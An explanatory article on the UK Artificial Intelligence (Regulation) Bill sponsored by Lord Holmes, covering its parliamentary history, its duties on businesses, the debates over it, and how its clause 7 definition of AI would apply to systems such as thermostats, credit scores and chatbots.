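# Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill and its definition of AI

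## What the Bill is and how far it got in Parliament

The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill is a proposed UK law that would create an AI Authority, place duties on any business that develops, deploys or uses AI, and set a general legal definition of AI. Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced it in the House of Lords in November 2023 and again in March 2025. Neither version has become law. The 2023 Bill passed the Lords but went no further, and the 2025 Bill was never debated. As of December 2026, neither is before Parliament.

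Lord Holmes won nine gold medals as a Paralympic swimmer and worked as a solicitor before he joined the Lords as a Conservative in 2013. He sat on the Lords select committee on artificial intelligence in 2017–18 and has tabled AI amendments to other bills.

### Bills without a government behind them

A private member's bill is a bill that a member of either House introduces without acting for the government. In the Lords, a ballot at the start of each parliamentary session sets the order in which the first 25 are introduced. The ballot that included Holmes's bill took place on 9 November 2023, according to UK Parliament's *Lords private members' bills ballot 2023* (2023), and Holmes reported in *Private Members’ Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* that his bill came out near the top. Peers have to submit a full draft to enter the ballot, so Holmes must have had a text, including the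 definition of AI, by early November 2023.

A good place in the ballot gives a private member's bill an early start but little else. The Lords set aside no fixed time for these bills and mostly consider them on Fridays, as the Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019) sets out. The main obstacle is the Commons, where the government controls most of the timetable. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] 2023-24*, a page on a bill-tracking website, describes Lords private members' bills as "extremely unlikely" to become law. Without government time, such a bill has to pass its Commons second reading without debate, and a single MP can stop it by objecting.

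UK Parliament's *Private Members' Bill (Starting in the House of Lords)* had 646 entries in spring 2026, but only a few, such as the Live Music Act 2012, had "Act" in the title, meaning they had become law. Many of the rest were reintroductions of earlier bills. The Divorce (Financial Provision) Bill, for example, appeared more than half a dozen times. Backbench MPs' bills that start in the Commons do not fare much better. In a January 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Private Members' Bills* (2026), the Leader of the Lords named only four that had become law in a session then about eighteen months old.

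Peers still bring these bills because they force a debate and require a minister to respond. Kennedys' *The future of UK AI regulation* (2024) described them as a way of testing parliamentary opinion on whether an area needs legislation, which a bill can do without becoming law.

### The nine clauses

The printed text, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, is five pages long. Clause 1 requires the Secretary of State to create the AI Authority, which would coordinate the "relevant regulators" (the existing ones, though the Bill doesn't define the phrase). Clause 2 lists principles for the Authority to have regard to. Clause 3 concerns regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products on real customers under a regulator's supervision. Clause 4 would make every business that develops, deploys or uses AI designate an AI officer. Clause 5 deals with training data,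 customer labelling and outside audits, and clause 6 with public engagement. Clause 7 defines AI. Clause 8 governs regulations, the secondary legislation that ministers make under an Act, and allows those regulations to create offences and fines. Clause 9 applies the Act to the whole UK from the day it passes. Most of the duties on business would arrive only through later regulations, so this is a framework bill, one that sets an outline and leaves much of the detail to ministers.

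### The 2023 Bill in the Lords

The 2023 Bill had its first reading in the Lords on 22 November 2023 and its second reading on 22 March 2024. The order of commitment was discharged on 24 April, and the third reading was on 10 May. These dates come from Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, which uses Parliament's data.

First reading is a formality, and there was no debate. Holmes declared his interests, and the House heard the Bill's title and ordered the text to be printed. Second reading is the debate on a bill's general principles, and it was the only long discussion this Bill had. In his opening speech, recorded in Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024), Holmes assured peers that the AI Authority would not be a huge new regulator.

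After second reading, the Lords normally commit a bill to a committee, often one that any peer can join, which examines it clause by clause. Peers propose amendments, and the sponsor has to explain what particular words are for. A peer who wanted to know whether clause 7 covers a spreadsheet formula or a thermostat could have asked at this stage. Peers propose many amendments just to get this kind of explanation, then withdraw them.

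The Bill had no committee or report stage in the Lords. On 24 April 2024 Holmes told the House that nobody had set down an amendment or asked to speak in committee, and moved "that the order of commitment be discharged". This motion cancels the committee stage, and the report stage with it, since there is nothing to report. Peers agreed without discussion. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024) records the entire exchange as two sentences from Holmes and the words "Motion agreed".

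The lack of amendments is weak evidence that peers approved of the Bill. Supporters had good reason not to propose any, because amendments take up time that a private member's bill does not have, and opponents could count on the Bill failing in the Commons. The Lords passed a general legal definition of AI that no one had proposed to amend, without the clause-by-clause discussion in which Holmes might have had to say what it covered.

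One committee, the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, reported on the Bill on 15 December 2023, three months before second reading. Its remit is the powers that bills give to ministers, not whether a definition works.

### Thirteen minutes at third reading

Third reading, on Friday 10 May 2024, began at 10:22 and was over by 10:35. The Lords made one change, a "privilege amendment" unrelated to AI, which is the only amendment either version of the Bill has had. The Commons claims sole authority over taxes and public spending, so when a bill that starts in the Lords might cost money, the Lords add a line declaring that it imposes no charge on the public. The Commons later removes the line. This Bill needed one because it would create a new public authority, which would cost money, and because clause 8 allows for fees.

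In the short debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Third Reading*, Lord Leong, for the Labour opposition, said that his party supported the principles behind the Bill and wished it well in the Commons. He added that a Labour government "would urgently introduce binding regulation". Viscount Camrose, the Conservative minister, said that the government did not support the Bill. He did not rule out future legislation, but he preferred to wait until the risks were better understood. He pointed to work already under way without a statute: regulators had published updates on their handling of AI, his department was setting up a team to monitor risks across sectors, and a steering committee would bring regulators and government together. Some of this overlapped with the coordinating job that clause 1 gives to the AI Authority, but a minister could drop any of it without asking Parliament.

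Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist, complained that Britain was losing the lead it had taken on AI, but Camrose disagreed. The Bill passed the Lords without a vote and went to the Commons.

### No first reading in the Commons

The Bill went no further than its third reading in the Lords. A Lords bill gets a first reading in the Commons only once an MP agrees to take charge of it, and there is no sign that any MP did. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024), the official entry, dates from 29 May 2024, nearly three weeks after third reading, and still lists the House of Lords as the Bill's "current house". The only text on file is from November 2023. A first reading in the Commons would have produced a recorded date and normally a new printing with a Commons number. Westminster Brief also marks the Commons stages "Not yet reached".

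The 2023 Bill never had a first reading in the Commons. Rishi Sunak called a general election and, as Kennedys noted, the Bill fell when Parliament was dissolved on 30 May, twenty days after it had left the Lords. More time would probably not have saved it, because his government opposed it.

### The 2025 Bill

After Labour won the election, Lord Holmes introduced a new version of the Bill on 4 March 2025 as HL Bill 76, replacing the earlier HL Bill 11.

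The two texts are the same in substance. Tom Whittaker of the law firm Burges Salmon wrote in Whittaker, in *AI Regulations for the UK?*

 that the Bill "remains the same" as in November 2023, and other accounts bear him out. The summary in Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2025 including establishment of AI Authority* (2025) gives the Authority functions that all appear in the 2023 text, and keeps the minister's power to dissolve it after consultation. The paraphrase of the definition in Clyde & Co's *The relaunched UK AI Regulation Bill* (2025) follows clause 7(1) limb by limb. The one difference to report is the year. The 2023 Bill would have become the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2024, a title that appears in clause 9 and again in a line that clause 4 would add to the Companies Act 2006. The 2025 Bill has "Act 2025" as its title, and presumably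 the Companies Act line moved with it. More than fifteen months of fast change in AI had gone by, and Holmes left the definition as it was.

Lord Holmes seems to regard the 2023 and 2025 Bills as a single bill. In his briefing of 3 February 2026, *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, he wrote that he had introduced the Bill in 2023. He did not mention the second introduction and referred readers to the 2023 text, although the 2025 Bill was still formally before Parliament.

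UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) has only two documents, the text and the minutes of 4 March 2025, and the Bill had no second reading. It lapsed when the 2024–26 session closed, between late April and the King's Speech in May 2026, without having been withdrawn or voted down. Parliament can carry government bills and a few special kinds of bill over to the next session, but not private members' bills.

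### Where things stand in December 2026

Holmes had not reintroduced the Bill in the 2026–27 session as of mid-November, according to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Bills*. The alphabetical list has no third version between the Artificial Intelligence (Consent and Misuse) Bill and the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, where it would appear. Those two bills started in the Commons and were awaiting second reading, so neither can be a peer's bill.

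Holmes has continued to campaign for AI legislation by other routes. On 4 June 2026 he opened a short Lords debate on whether there was a case for an AI bill covering every sector, and argued that there was. The minister replied, in the transcript from Westminster Brief, that most AI systems "should be regulated at the point of use", by the regulators who already know each sector. Several peers asked what had happened to Labour's promise of binding rules, and one pointed out that the King's Speech had contained no AI bill. Another had drafted a bill to put the government's AI Security Institute on a statutory footing, but it was not drawn in the ballot. In July Holmes moved a batch of AI amendments to the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which, as a government bill, had a much better chance of becoming law than a private member's bill.

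An AI statute has gained some support since then. On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for one in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee's chair, the MP Alex Sobel, wants a single AI regulator with enforcement powers, which goes well beyond the coordinating body in clause 1 of Holmes's Bill.

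## What the Bill would require, and the arguments over it

Because this is a framework bill, the version the House of Lords printed in November 2023 would have made only one change to the law for companies on the day it passed, a short addition to the Companies Act 2006. The Secretary of State would have to impose everything else through regulations, but the Bill sets no deadline for making them. Before making the regulations that impose the main duties on business, the Secretary of State must consult the AI Authority, which would also have to be created by regulations.

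### The AI Authority and its principles

Clause 1 gives the AI Authority eleven functions. The Authority would make sure that existing regulators take account of AI, and that they do so consistently. To find gaps in regulation, it would work out which regulator is responsible for what, coordinate a review of existing law on matters such as product safety and privacy, and judge how well the overall system was working. It would also monitor AI risks across the economy, scan for new developments, and accredit the independent auditors that clause 5 relies on. Its remaining functions are to support testbeds and sandboxes, education, and compatibility with other countries' rules.

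The Authority's listed functions do not allow it to investigate a company, hear a complaint or take a product off the market. It must "ensure" that regulators take account of AI, but it cannot instruct a regulator that refuses.

Clause 2 sets out fourteen principles to which the Authority must "have regard", which means it must consider them but may decide against them. Five come from the UK government's March 2023 White Paper, "A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation": safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The White Paper asked existing regulators to apply these five but did not place them under a legal duty to do so.

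The other nine go beyond that list. Three concern businesses, which should be open about their AI, test it thoroughly and obey the law. Five concern AI itself, which should, for example, be "inclusive by design" and meet the needs of older and disabled people. One of these five is that AI should generate data that is "findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable", a standard from scientific data management that makes little sense for some AI, such as a spam filter. The last principle is that any burden a rule places on someone in respect of AI should be proportionate to the benefits, given the risk, the cost and the effect on UK competitiveness.

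The sandboxes in clause 3 follow a scheme for financial technology that the UK started in 2016 and that, according to Holmes, more than 50 jurisdictions have copied. The clause's wording still reflects this origin in finance. It opens the sandboxes to "authorised firms", firms that need authorisation, and technology firms that work with companies "doing regulated activities". A company that sells recruitment software to shops and factories doesn't obviously fit any of these categories.

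Clause 6 would require the Authority to run a long-term programme of public engagement and to ask the public how best to do so. Holmes called this "probably the most important clause in the Bill", because he thought people would not trust AI without it.

### Officers, records, warnings and audits

Clauses 4 and 5 set out the main duties on business, which the minister "must by regulations" impose.

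Clause 4 would require a business to have an AI officer, who would have to ensure that the business uses AI in a safe, ethical, unbiased and non-discriminatory way and, "so far as reasonably practicable", that the data it uses in AI is unbiased. The qualification applies only to the data, so the duty to ensure unbiased use is absolute as drafted.

Clause 4 would also amend the Companies Act to require a company's annual strategic report to cover any development, deployment or use of AI, and to give the AI officer's name and activities. Holmes described these reporting requirements as "well understood by any business", but they would be added to section 414C(7), which applies only to quoted companies, broadly those with shares listed on a major stock exchange. Those companies would have to name an AI officer before any regulations required them to appoint one.

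Clause 5 would require anyone "involved in training AI" to give the Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property they used, and to assure it that they had informed consent and had complied with copyright. Anyone supplying a product or service involving AI would have to give customers "clear and unambiguous health warnings", labelling, and a chance to refuse in advance. Every business that develops, deploys or uses AI would have to let accredited auditors examine its processes and systems. A layout error puts the labelling and audit duties under the heading of people who train AI, though the intention is clear enough.

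Clause 8 sets no maximum for the fines that regulations could impose. Both Houses would have to approve any regulations that created offences, fees or fines. Regulations that required an AI officer or an audit without imposing a penalty would become law unless either House voted them down.

### A furniture maker with a CV-screening tool

A furniture maker with twelve employees might subscribe to software that ranks job applications. Even if that software counted as AI under the Bill's broad definition, nothing would change for the firm on the day the Bill passed, because it is not a quoted company.

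Once the clause 4 regulations are in force, the firm needs an AI officer, probably the owner or whoever handles the hiring. This person must ensure that the firm uses the software without bias, but cannot inspect the model or the data behind it. Amazon dropped a recruitment tool in 2018 because it marked down CVs that mentioned "women's" activities, as Holmes recounts in *AI 8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate* (2025). The tool had learned from years of mostly male hiring. An AI officer at a furniture maker would see only the rankings of a few dozen applicants a year, too few to reveal a pattern like that.

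The vendor is responsible for the record of training data. But if the firm lets the vendor tune the software on data about the firm's past hires, the firm may also count as "involved in training AI", and would then need informed consent from people who applied years ago.

The vendor has to warn the furniture maker, which is its customer. The furniture maker doesn't have to warn its own customers, because the tables they buy contain no AI. No one has to tell the job applicants that software ranked their CVs, because they aren't customers of either company. One of the clause 2 principles is that a business should be transparent about its AI, but only the Authority has to consider that principle.

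Finally, the firm would have to admit an accredited auditor. The Bill leaves open how often audits would happen, who would pay for them, and what the auditor could learn when the model runs on the vendor's servers. The rejected applicant would gain almost nothing from the firm having an officer and an audit.

### Gaps in the rules and routes to redress

Holmes built much of his case on the example of a rejected applicant. At the Bill's second reading in March 2024, recorded in Hansard, he asked where people could go if an AI tool wrongly kept them off a shortlist. He argued that voluntary principles leave gaps between regulators, and that people affected by those gaps have no redress.

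Peers gave good evidence of gaps in regulation. Lord Young of Cookham, a former Conservative minister, said that the Department for Education, Ofsted, Ofqual and the Office for Students each cover part of education, and he could not tell which of them was looking at AI that marks homework. He had also searched the White Paper for a list of the UK's regulators and found none. He wanted to keep the Bill's gap analysis even if the rest of the Bill fell. In February 2026 Computer Weekly reported that at least 13 UK regulators had some AI remit, but none was dedicated to AI.

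Viscount Camrose, the Conservative minister, replied that regulators could act at once within their existing remits, with £10 million to improve their AI skills, and that officials would review gaps in their powers. He also expected, after a trial period, to put regulators under a legal duty to have due regard to the five principles, so he and Holmes disagreed mainly about timing on this point.

The Labour minister Baroness Lloyd answered the same question less convincingly in June 2026, when Holmes asked her what happens in a domain with no competent regulator. She said that consistency is not always the first priority and that each regulator is well placed to apply its own duties to AI (Hansard, 2026), but that doesn't help where there is no regulator.

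The premise about redress is weaker. Holmes acknowledges in his report that a rejected applicant can bring a discrimination claim under the Equality Act 2010. But applicants often don't know that software was involved, and the Bill would not require anyone to tell them. It also would not create a complaints route or a right to sue. At best, the Authority's gap analysis might lead Parliament to add one later.

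Holmes's report applies the Bill to eight people, whom he calls archetypes drawn from real situations: a voter, a scam victim, a benefit claimant, a job seeker, a teenager attached to a chatbot, a photographer, a transplant patient and a headteacher. For each, he lists the clauses that could help. He cites clause 4, on AI officers, only for the job seeker. For the benefit claimant, he cites only the clause 2 principles and another peer's bill on algorithms in the public sector. Clause 4 would not cover the Department for Work and Pensions because it is not a business. For the scam victim, who is deceived by a clone of their boss's voice, he cites the labelling clause among others, but fraudsters are unlikely to label their calls.

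The Bill fits the photographer's case best. Developers would have to disclose what they had trained on and show that they had consent. But clause 5 would also let ministers treat consent as implied unless someone opts out. Holmes's report describes creators fighting an opt-out scheme because they found it slow and perhaps technically impossible to use. The Bill also has no provision on payment, though Lord Freyberg, who spoke for visual artists at second reading, would have liked one.

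### Too early, too heavy, too central

Camrose's general objection was that legislating too soon could produce measures that were ineffective, disproportionate or quickly out of date. Holmes asked what the government expected to know in twelve months that it did not already know, and argued that broad principles can adapt through case law. His argument was the stronger one on rules going out of date, since the Authority's functions and principles are too general to age quickly, but that does not settle whether the measures would be proportionate.

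Camrose said it was too early to require AI officers even for the most capable systems, and that the requirement could become burdensome "in a way that is disproportionate to risk for most uses of AI". Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher and self-described fan of the Bill, saw an opportunity in the requirement, because the head of a privacy professionals' association had told her that the world would need hundreds of thousands of trained AI staff. Holmes answered the concern about burden by saying that the officer is a role and not necessarily a person, that a start-up would not need a whole employee for it, and that the proportionality principle would apply.

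The text supports the first two parts of this answer but not the third. Proportionality is one of the principles to which the Authority must have regard, but the minister writes the clause 4 regulations after consulting the Authority. Those regulations must require "any business" using AI to have an officer, with no exemption for small firms or low-risk uses. Clause 5 allows "different provision for different cases", but clause 4 has no such wording. Ministers could use a separate power to lighten the officer's duties, so the officer at the furniture maker might have very little to do, but they could not easily excuse the firm from having one. An exemption for small firms or trivial uses would have answered most of Camrose's objection, and could have been added at a committee stage.

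Baroness Stowell, the Conservative who chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, refused to support the Bill because she disagreed with "the concept of an AI authority". She wanted existing regulators to have the powers they needed, and feared that extensive rules would entrench the largest companies. Lord Ranger, another Conservative, doubted that a single authority could regulate AI and thought this one would need "vast cross-cutting capability and resources". Holmes had already said in his opening speech that the Authority would be not much bigger in scope than the unit the government was planning inside its technology department, and that it would look across the existing regulators without replacing them.

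Holmes is right that the Authority's powers would be slight, but it would still have to receive training-data records from every developer and accredit enough auditors to cover every business that uses AI. When Lord Davies of Brixton asked about the undefined phrase "relevant regulators", Holmes conceded that he was letting the phrase do "some quite heavy lifting". He meant all the economic regulators and any other regulator whose sector uses AI. Some of the Bill's supporters wanted a much stronger body. Lord Fairfax called for a dedicated and very well-funded AI regulator, which the Bill would not create.

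Baroness Moyo, an economist, supported the Bill but thought it gave too much weight to risk. She worried that the Authority would treat innovation as a secondary aim, and pointed to two places where the text mentions innovation or opportunity. The Bill also requires the Authority to help innovators get new products to market, and its proportionality principle refers to UK competitiveness. Still, most of the Authority's listed functions involve checking and monitoring, which might well shape how a new body approaches its work.

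The "health warnings" had few defenders. Ranger thought they would damage trust in AI. Camrose objected that the technology for labelling and identifying AI was at an early stage and unproven at scale. This is a fair point about marking AI-generated images, but a shop needs no special technology to put up a notice that its chatbot is a machine. A better objection is that warnings on every product involving AI would soon be so common that customers would stop reading them.

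### What ministers could undo

In December 2023 the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *4th Report of Session 2023–24* drew the House's attention to "wide powers to rewrite significant parts of the Bill". Ministers could change all eleven functions of the Authority, all fourteen principles and the definition of a sandbox. They could also dissolve the Authority. The committee acknowledged that private members draft their bills without the government's lawyers, but applied its usual standards.

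Holmes's main argument is that principles belong in statute because a government can ignore voluntary ones. But under his Bill, a minister who disliked the principles could rewrite them after a consultation, with the approval of both Houses. Dissolving the Authority might be easier. The Secretary of State "may by regulations amend" its functions "and may dissolve" it, and it is not clear that dissolving it requires regulations, and therefore a vote. Although created by statute, the Authority would not be much safer than the AI Security Institute, the government unit that tests advanced models. In June 2026 Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, warned that a future government could shut the Institute down overnight.

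### Labour in office

In opposition, Labour backed the Bill's principles, but Baroness Twycross said at second reading that the party remained "open-minded on the current situation and solution". In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new government committed to binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, a commitment the Labour peer Lord Watson reminded ministers of two years later. These rules would have been much narrower than Holmes's Bill, applying to a handful of companies and not to the furniture maker.

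Even the narrower law did not appear. During 2025 Lord Vallance, the science minister, told Holmes that the consultation on an AI bill would not come in September and that he could not say when it would, according to Hansard. In evidence on UK Parliament's website, a witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". When Holmes raised the matter again on 17 November 2025, Baroness Lloyd replied that she could not confirm the timing of any bill, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). Holmes said that Labour had inherited the Conservatives' policy of "wait and see".

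By mid-2026 the government had come to prefer regulating AI through existing regulators. In January ministers wrote to 19 of them asking for plans to enable safe AI innovation. The King's Speech in May included a bill on regulation and growth, with powers to set up regulatory sandboxes across the economy. Those powers are the closest the government has come to adopting one of Holmes's clauses. When Lord Harper, a Conservative, asked in June why Labour had changed course, Lloyd again argued for regulating AI at the point of use.

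The Joint Committee on Human Rights rejected this approach in September. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot or prevent harm. The committee wants an AI bill that bases duties on risk and a company's place in the supply chain. It called for a ban on some uses, prior approval for others that carry a high risk, and lighter requirements for low-risk systems. A single independent regulator would set codes of practice, take concerns from the public and punish wrongdoing.

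These proposals would treat the furniture maker quite differently from how Holmes's Bill would. The vendor that built a biased tool would bear more of the responsibility for it. Where a system can significantly affect people, someone would have to disclose when and how it is used, so an applicant could learn that software had ranked their CV.

The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026. It came on 20 November and stressed the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 1 December, campaigners complained that no response had appeared, so they may have missed the reply.

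Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in July 2026, has since given the government a different reason to wait. Asked about an AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come before further national legislation, Business Quarter reported. On 30 November he set out four principles to a committee of senior MPs: human control of AI, transparency from developers, independent checks, and AI for good. The MP Liam Byrne published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham was concerned that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, perhaps faster than anyone can oversee them. He wants the G20 countries to agree common safeguards at their November 2027 summit. The government has set no timetable for a bill. For now, a British firm that screens job applicants with bought-in software has to comply with data protection and equality law, but there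 is no general AI statute.

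## How the Bill defines artificial intelligence

Clause 7 defines "AI", and every duty in the Bill, from AI officers to audits, depends on that definition. According to Hansard, Lord Holmes told peers at second reading that he had drawn it "deliberately broadly" and that they "should certainly debate this". Viscount Chandos said he looked forward to addressing the Bill's detailed issues later, and another peer left the "minutiae" to committee, but the Bill never had a committee stage.

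Clause 7(1) defines AI by what a device or a piece of software can do. Clause 7(2) then adds generative AI.

### The elements of clause 7(1)

The definition in the text printed by the House of Lords starts with "technology enabling the programming or training of a device or software". Read literally, this describes the tools for making AI, such as a programming language or a machine-learning library, and leaves out the finished product. A court would almost certainly treat the finished product as AI too, because the rest of the Bill makes little sense otherwise. Clause 5 concerns products "involving AI", and clause 7(2) counts language models as AI, though they are the result of training. The literal wording also covers ordinary programming languages, because they enable people to program software to do everything on the clause's list and nothing in the clause excludes them.

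The Bill's definition of AI refers to "programming or training". In programming, a person writes the rules, while in training, software adjusts itself to fit examples. Either is enough, so the definition doesn't require any learning.

The device or software must then perform three tasks. They are joined by "and", so it has to perform all of them.

It must first "perceive environments through the use of data". A self-driving car with cameras clearly does this. Software that reads a loan application is harder to classify, because it uses data about a person but doesn't sense anything. If any data about the outside world is enough, almost all software meets this requirement. If perception requires something like a sensor, the definition excludes most office software, including the tool that ranks CVs for the furniture maker. The broad reading fits the Bill better, because Holmes meant the Bill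 to help rejected job applicants and people refused a loan.

Next, it must interpret data using processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities". "Designed" refers to the builders' intent, so a program that does its job badly still counts. "Approximate" is easy to satisfy. But the Bill doesn't define "cognitive abilities". Adding up a column of figures takes thought when a person does it, so on the widest reading a pocket calculator would meet this requirement. Most of the hard cases depend on how broadly a court would be willing to read the phrase.

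Finally, it must "make recommendations, predictions or decisions". Any one of the three is enough, and a recommendation counts even if a person makes the final decision. The list does not mention outputs such as essays or pictures.

All of this must be done "with a view to achieving a specific objective". This requirement excludes very little, since people nearly always write software for some purpose. It fits a general chatbot least well, because users ask it for recipes, legal advice and computer code, but answering each question probably counts as a specific objective.

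### The same words in national security law

The definition in clause 7(1) was already part of UK law when Holmes introduced the Bill. It appears in Schedule 3 to *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), regulations that list 17 sectors in which buyers must notify the government before they take over certain companies. The two definitions are identical except for the paragraph numbering and the abbreviation "AI", which the Bill adds. Holmes did not mention the regulations in his opening speech.

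In the 2021 Regulations, the definition is only the first part of a test. Slaughter and May's *How does the National Security and Investment Act affect AI?* explains that the target company must research AI, or develop or produce goods, software or technology that use it, for at least one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security. A company that only uses AI is unlikely to meet the test. The law firm's summary joins the three tasks in the definition with "and/or", which would make the definition far wider, but the Regulations and the Bill both use "and".

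The Bill leaves out the three purposes and applies the same definition to any business that "develops, deploys or uses" AI. Buying the furniture maker would not require notification under the 2021 Regulations, but the company would need an AI officer under the Bill.

The Bill also leaves out the 2021 Regulations' definitions of "cognitive abilities" and "technology". The Regulations limit "cognitive abilities" to nine things. Some are plainly mental, such as reasoning, learning and abstract thinking, but the list also includes perception, decision-making and "organisation". Without that list, a court would have to give the phrase its ordinary meaning, which might be wider (memory and imagination are cognitive abilities too) or narrower (a judge might exclude "organisation" because it could describe any filing system). The court could look at the 2021 list for guidance but would not have to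 follow it. The Regulations take their definition of "technology" from export control law, where the word refers to technical information for developing, producing or using goods. This makes the opening phrase about "technology enabling the programming or training" less strange, because there is good reason for a regime that screens takeovers to cover know-how as well as products. In the Bill, "technology" has only its everyday meaning.

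The definition caused problems even though three purposes limited it. According to Slaughter and May, AI accounted for nearly 20% of mandatory notifications in the regime's first three months. Taylor Wessing (2026) called the definition "very broad" and reported that companies had struggled to tell whether AI was being used to track people, objects or events.

In July 2025 the government proposed changing how the National Security and Investment Act regulations cover AI. According to Ashurst's *Proposed updates to the UK National Security and Investment Act Regulations* (2025), the rules would no longer cover companies that use off-the-shelf consumer AI in their internal processes, and would concentrate on those that develop AI, materially change what it can do, or carry out certain kinds of safety and security testing. The draft would also replace the wording that the Bill shares with a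 new definition. Nathdwarawala (2025), in *Navigating the proposed NSIA reforms*, quoted it as covering "a machine-based system" that can work out from its input how to produce outputs such as decisions, recommendations, predictions and digital content.

Some of the 25 responses on AI complained that the draft was still too broad and would catch routine business activity. On 12 March 2026, in the UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), ministers agreed to narrow it further by excluding licensed third-party AI systems, the routine business use of AI that isn't sold to consumers, and some of the modifications and tests that companies carry out when deploying a system. The definition would then cover only companies that create or modify AI systems, along with some testing related to national security.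 The government's response did not include the final text, so the new definition may have changed since the draft.

Ministers still have to make the amending regulations. In July 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* said only that the government "intends to lay" them. On 28 September, *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI, described the changes as still "subject to secondary legislation", and there was no news of any amending regulations by early December. Until the regulations take effect, the 2021 definition remains law.

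Not all of the government's reasons apply to the Bill. The government wants to avoid screening harmless takeovers, whereas Holmes wants to protect people from the AI that ordinary businesses use, so he has good reason to include users. But companies and their lawyers have had almost five years of practice with this definition, in a regime with two further filters, and it was still hard to apply. Under the Bill, every business in the country would have to apply it without either filter.

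### What clause 7(2) adds

Clause 7(2) provides that AI "includes generative AI", which it defines as "deep or large language models able to generate text and other content". A large language model is a neural network trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, and it generates text by repeatedly making that prediction. "Deep" usually describes a neural network with many layers.

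The word "includes" in clause 7(2) could clarify clause 7(1) or extend it. If it clarifies, Parliament would be declaring that language models already perform the three tasks in clause 7(1). A chatbot would then perceive an environment when it reads a typed question, and make a prediction or decision when it writes a reply. These words would have to mean the same for other software, so a program that reads a loan form would perceive an environment too. If "includes" extends the definition, language models count whether or not they perform the three tasks, and clause 7(1) can keep a narrower meaning for everything else, which makes the definition as a whole narrower than under the first reading.

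The second reading is more natural. People would not ordinarily call a poem a recommendation, a prediction or a decision, so clause 7(2) seems to add something that was missing. The wording of clause 7(1) also dates from 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. The argument for the first reading is that, technically, a language model predicts text one fragment of a word at a time. But if internal calculations count as predictions, nearly every neural network makes them, and the third task hardly limits the definition.

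### Five systems

Clause 7 never became law, so no court has interpreted it. The conclusions below come from analysing its wording, and a lawyer could reasonably argue for a different conclusion in each case.

A basic digital thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a setting, and switches the boiler on or off. It perceives its environment more literally than a chatbot does, it has an objective, and switching on the boiler is arguably a decision. But comparing two numbers is hardly an attempt to approximate a cognitive ability, so the best reading is that the thermostat is not AI. The rival reading relies on the 2021 list, in which both perception and decision-making are cognitive abilities. If a court adopted that list and took it literally, the thermostat would count as AI, and the shop selling it would have to give customers a health warning. Clause 7 probably does cover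 a thermostat that learns when a family usually comes home and warms the house beforehand, because it has learned from data and makes predictions.

Hand-written loan rules are the hardest of the five cases to classify. Suppose a lender's software refuses anyone who earns under £20,000 or has missed a payment in the past year, and offers everyone else up to three times their income. The definition covers programmed software as well as trained software, and this software takes in data about an applicant and makes a decision. Whether clause 7 covers it depends on whether the processing is "designed to approximate cognitive abilities". On the best reading it is, because the lender built the software to replace a loan officer's judgement. On the rival reading, the people who wrote the rules did all the thinking and the software only compares numbers, much as the thermostat does. This second argument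 gets stronger as the list of rules gets shorter, but clause 7 gives no way to tell how short the list must be for the argument to succeed.

The legal blog Data Protection Report also called the definition "very broad" and said it might cover sophisticated robotic process automation (software that carries out repetitive office tasks), even when the software makes no autonomous decisions. It expected the definition to need refining if the Bill went further.

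A regression credit score is easier to classify. The lender takes the records of past borrowers and fits a formula to them, typically p = 1/(1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)). Here p is the estimated chance that an applicant will fail to repay, each x is a fact about the applicant, such as income or number of missed payments, and each b is a weight that the computer sets to fit the records. This is a simple form of training, and the result is plainly a prediction. The best reading is that clause 7 covers the score, since estimating from experience who will repay is what a loan officer does. A lender could object that statisticians used formulas like this long before anyone called them AI, and that this one is designed to fit data, not to imitate thought. But if the score is AI, then so is much of the ordinary statistics used in banking and insurance, including formulas that a clerk could work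 out on paper.

Clause 7(2) covers a text chatbot built on a large language model almost by name. Read strictly, the phrase "text and other content" would exclude a model that can write only text. A court would surely reject that reading because it leaves out the most obvious example of generative AI, perhaps by treating computer code as other content or by reading "and" loosely. A scripted chatbot that offers customers a menu of questions and stock answers isn't a language model, so it would have to meet clause 7(1), and probably wouldn't.

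The definition handles diffusion image generators worst. Developers build these by adding random noise to a large set of pictures in stages, until only static is left, and training a neural network to estimate the noise at each stage. To make a new picture, the program starts from static and repeatedly removes the noise that the network estimates, guided by a written description. The program may use a language model to process the description, but the network that produces the image is not a language model. A picture is also not plainly a recommendation, a prediction or a decision, so clause 7(1) doesn't clearly cover these generators either.

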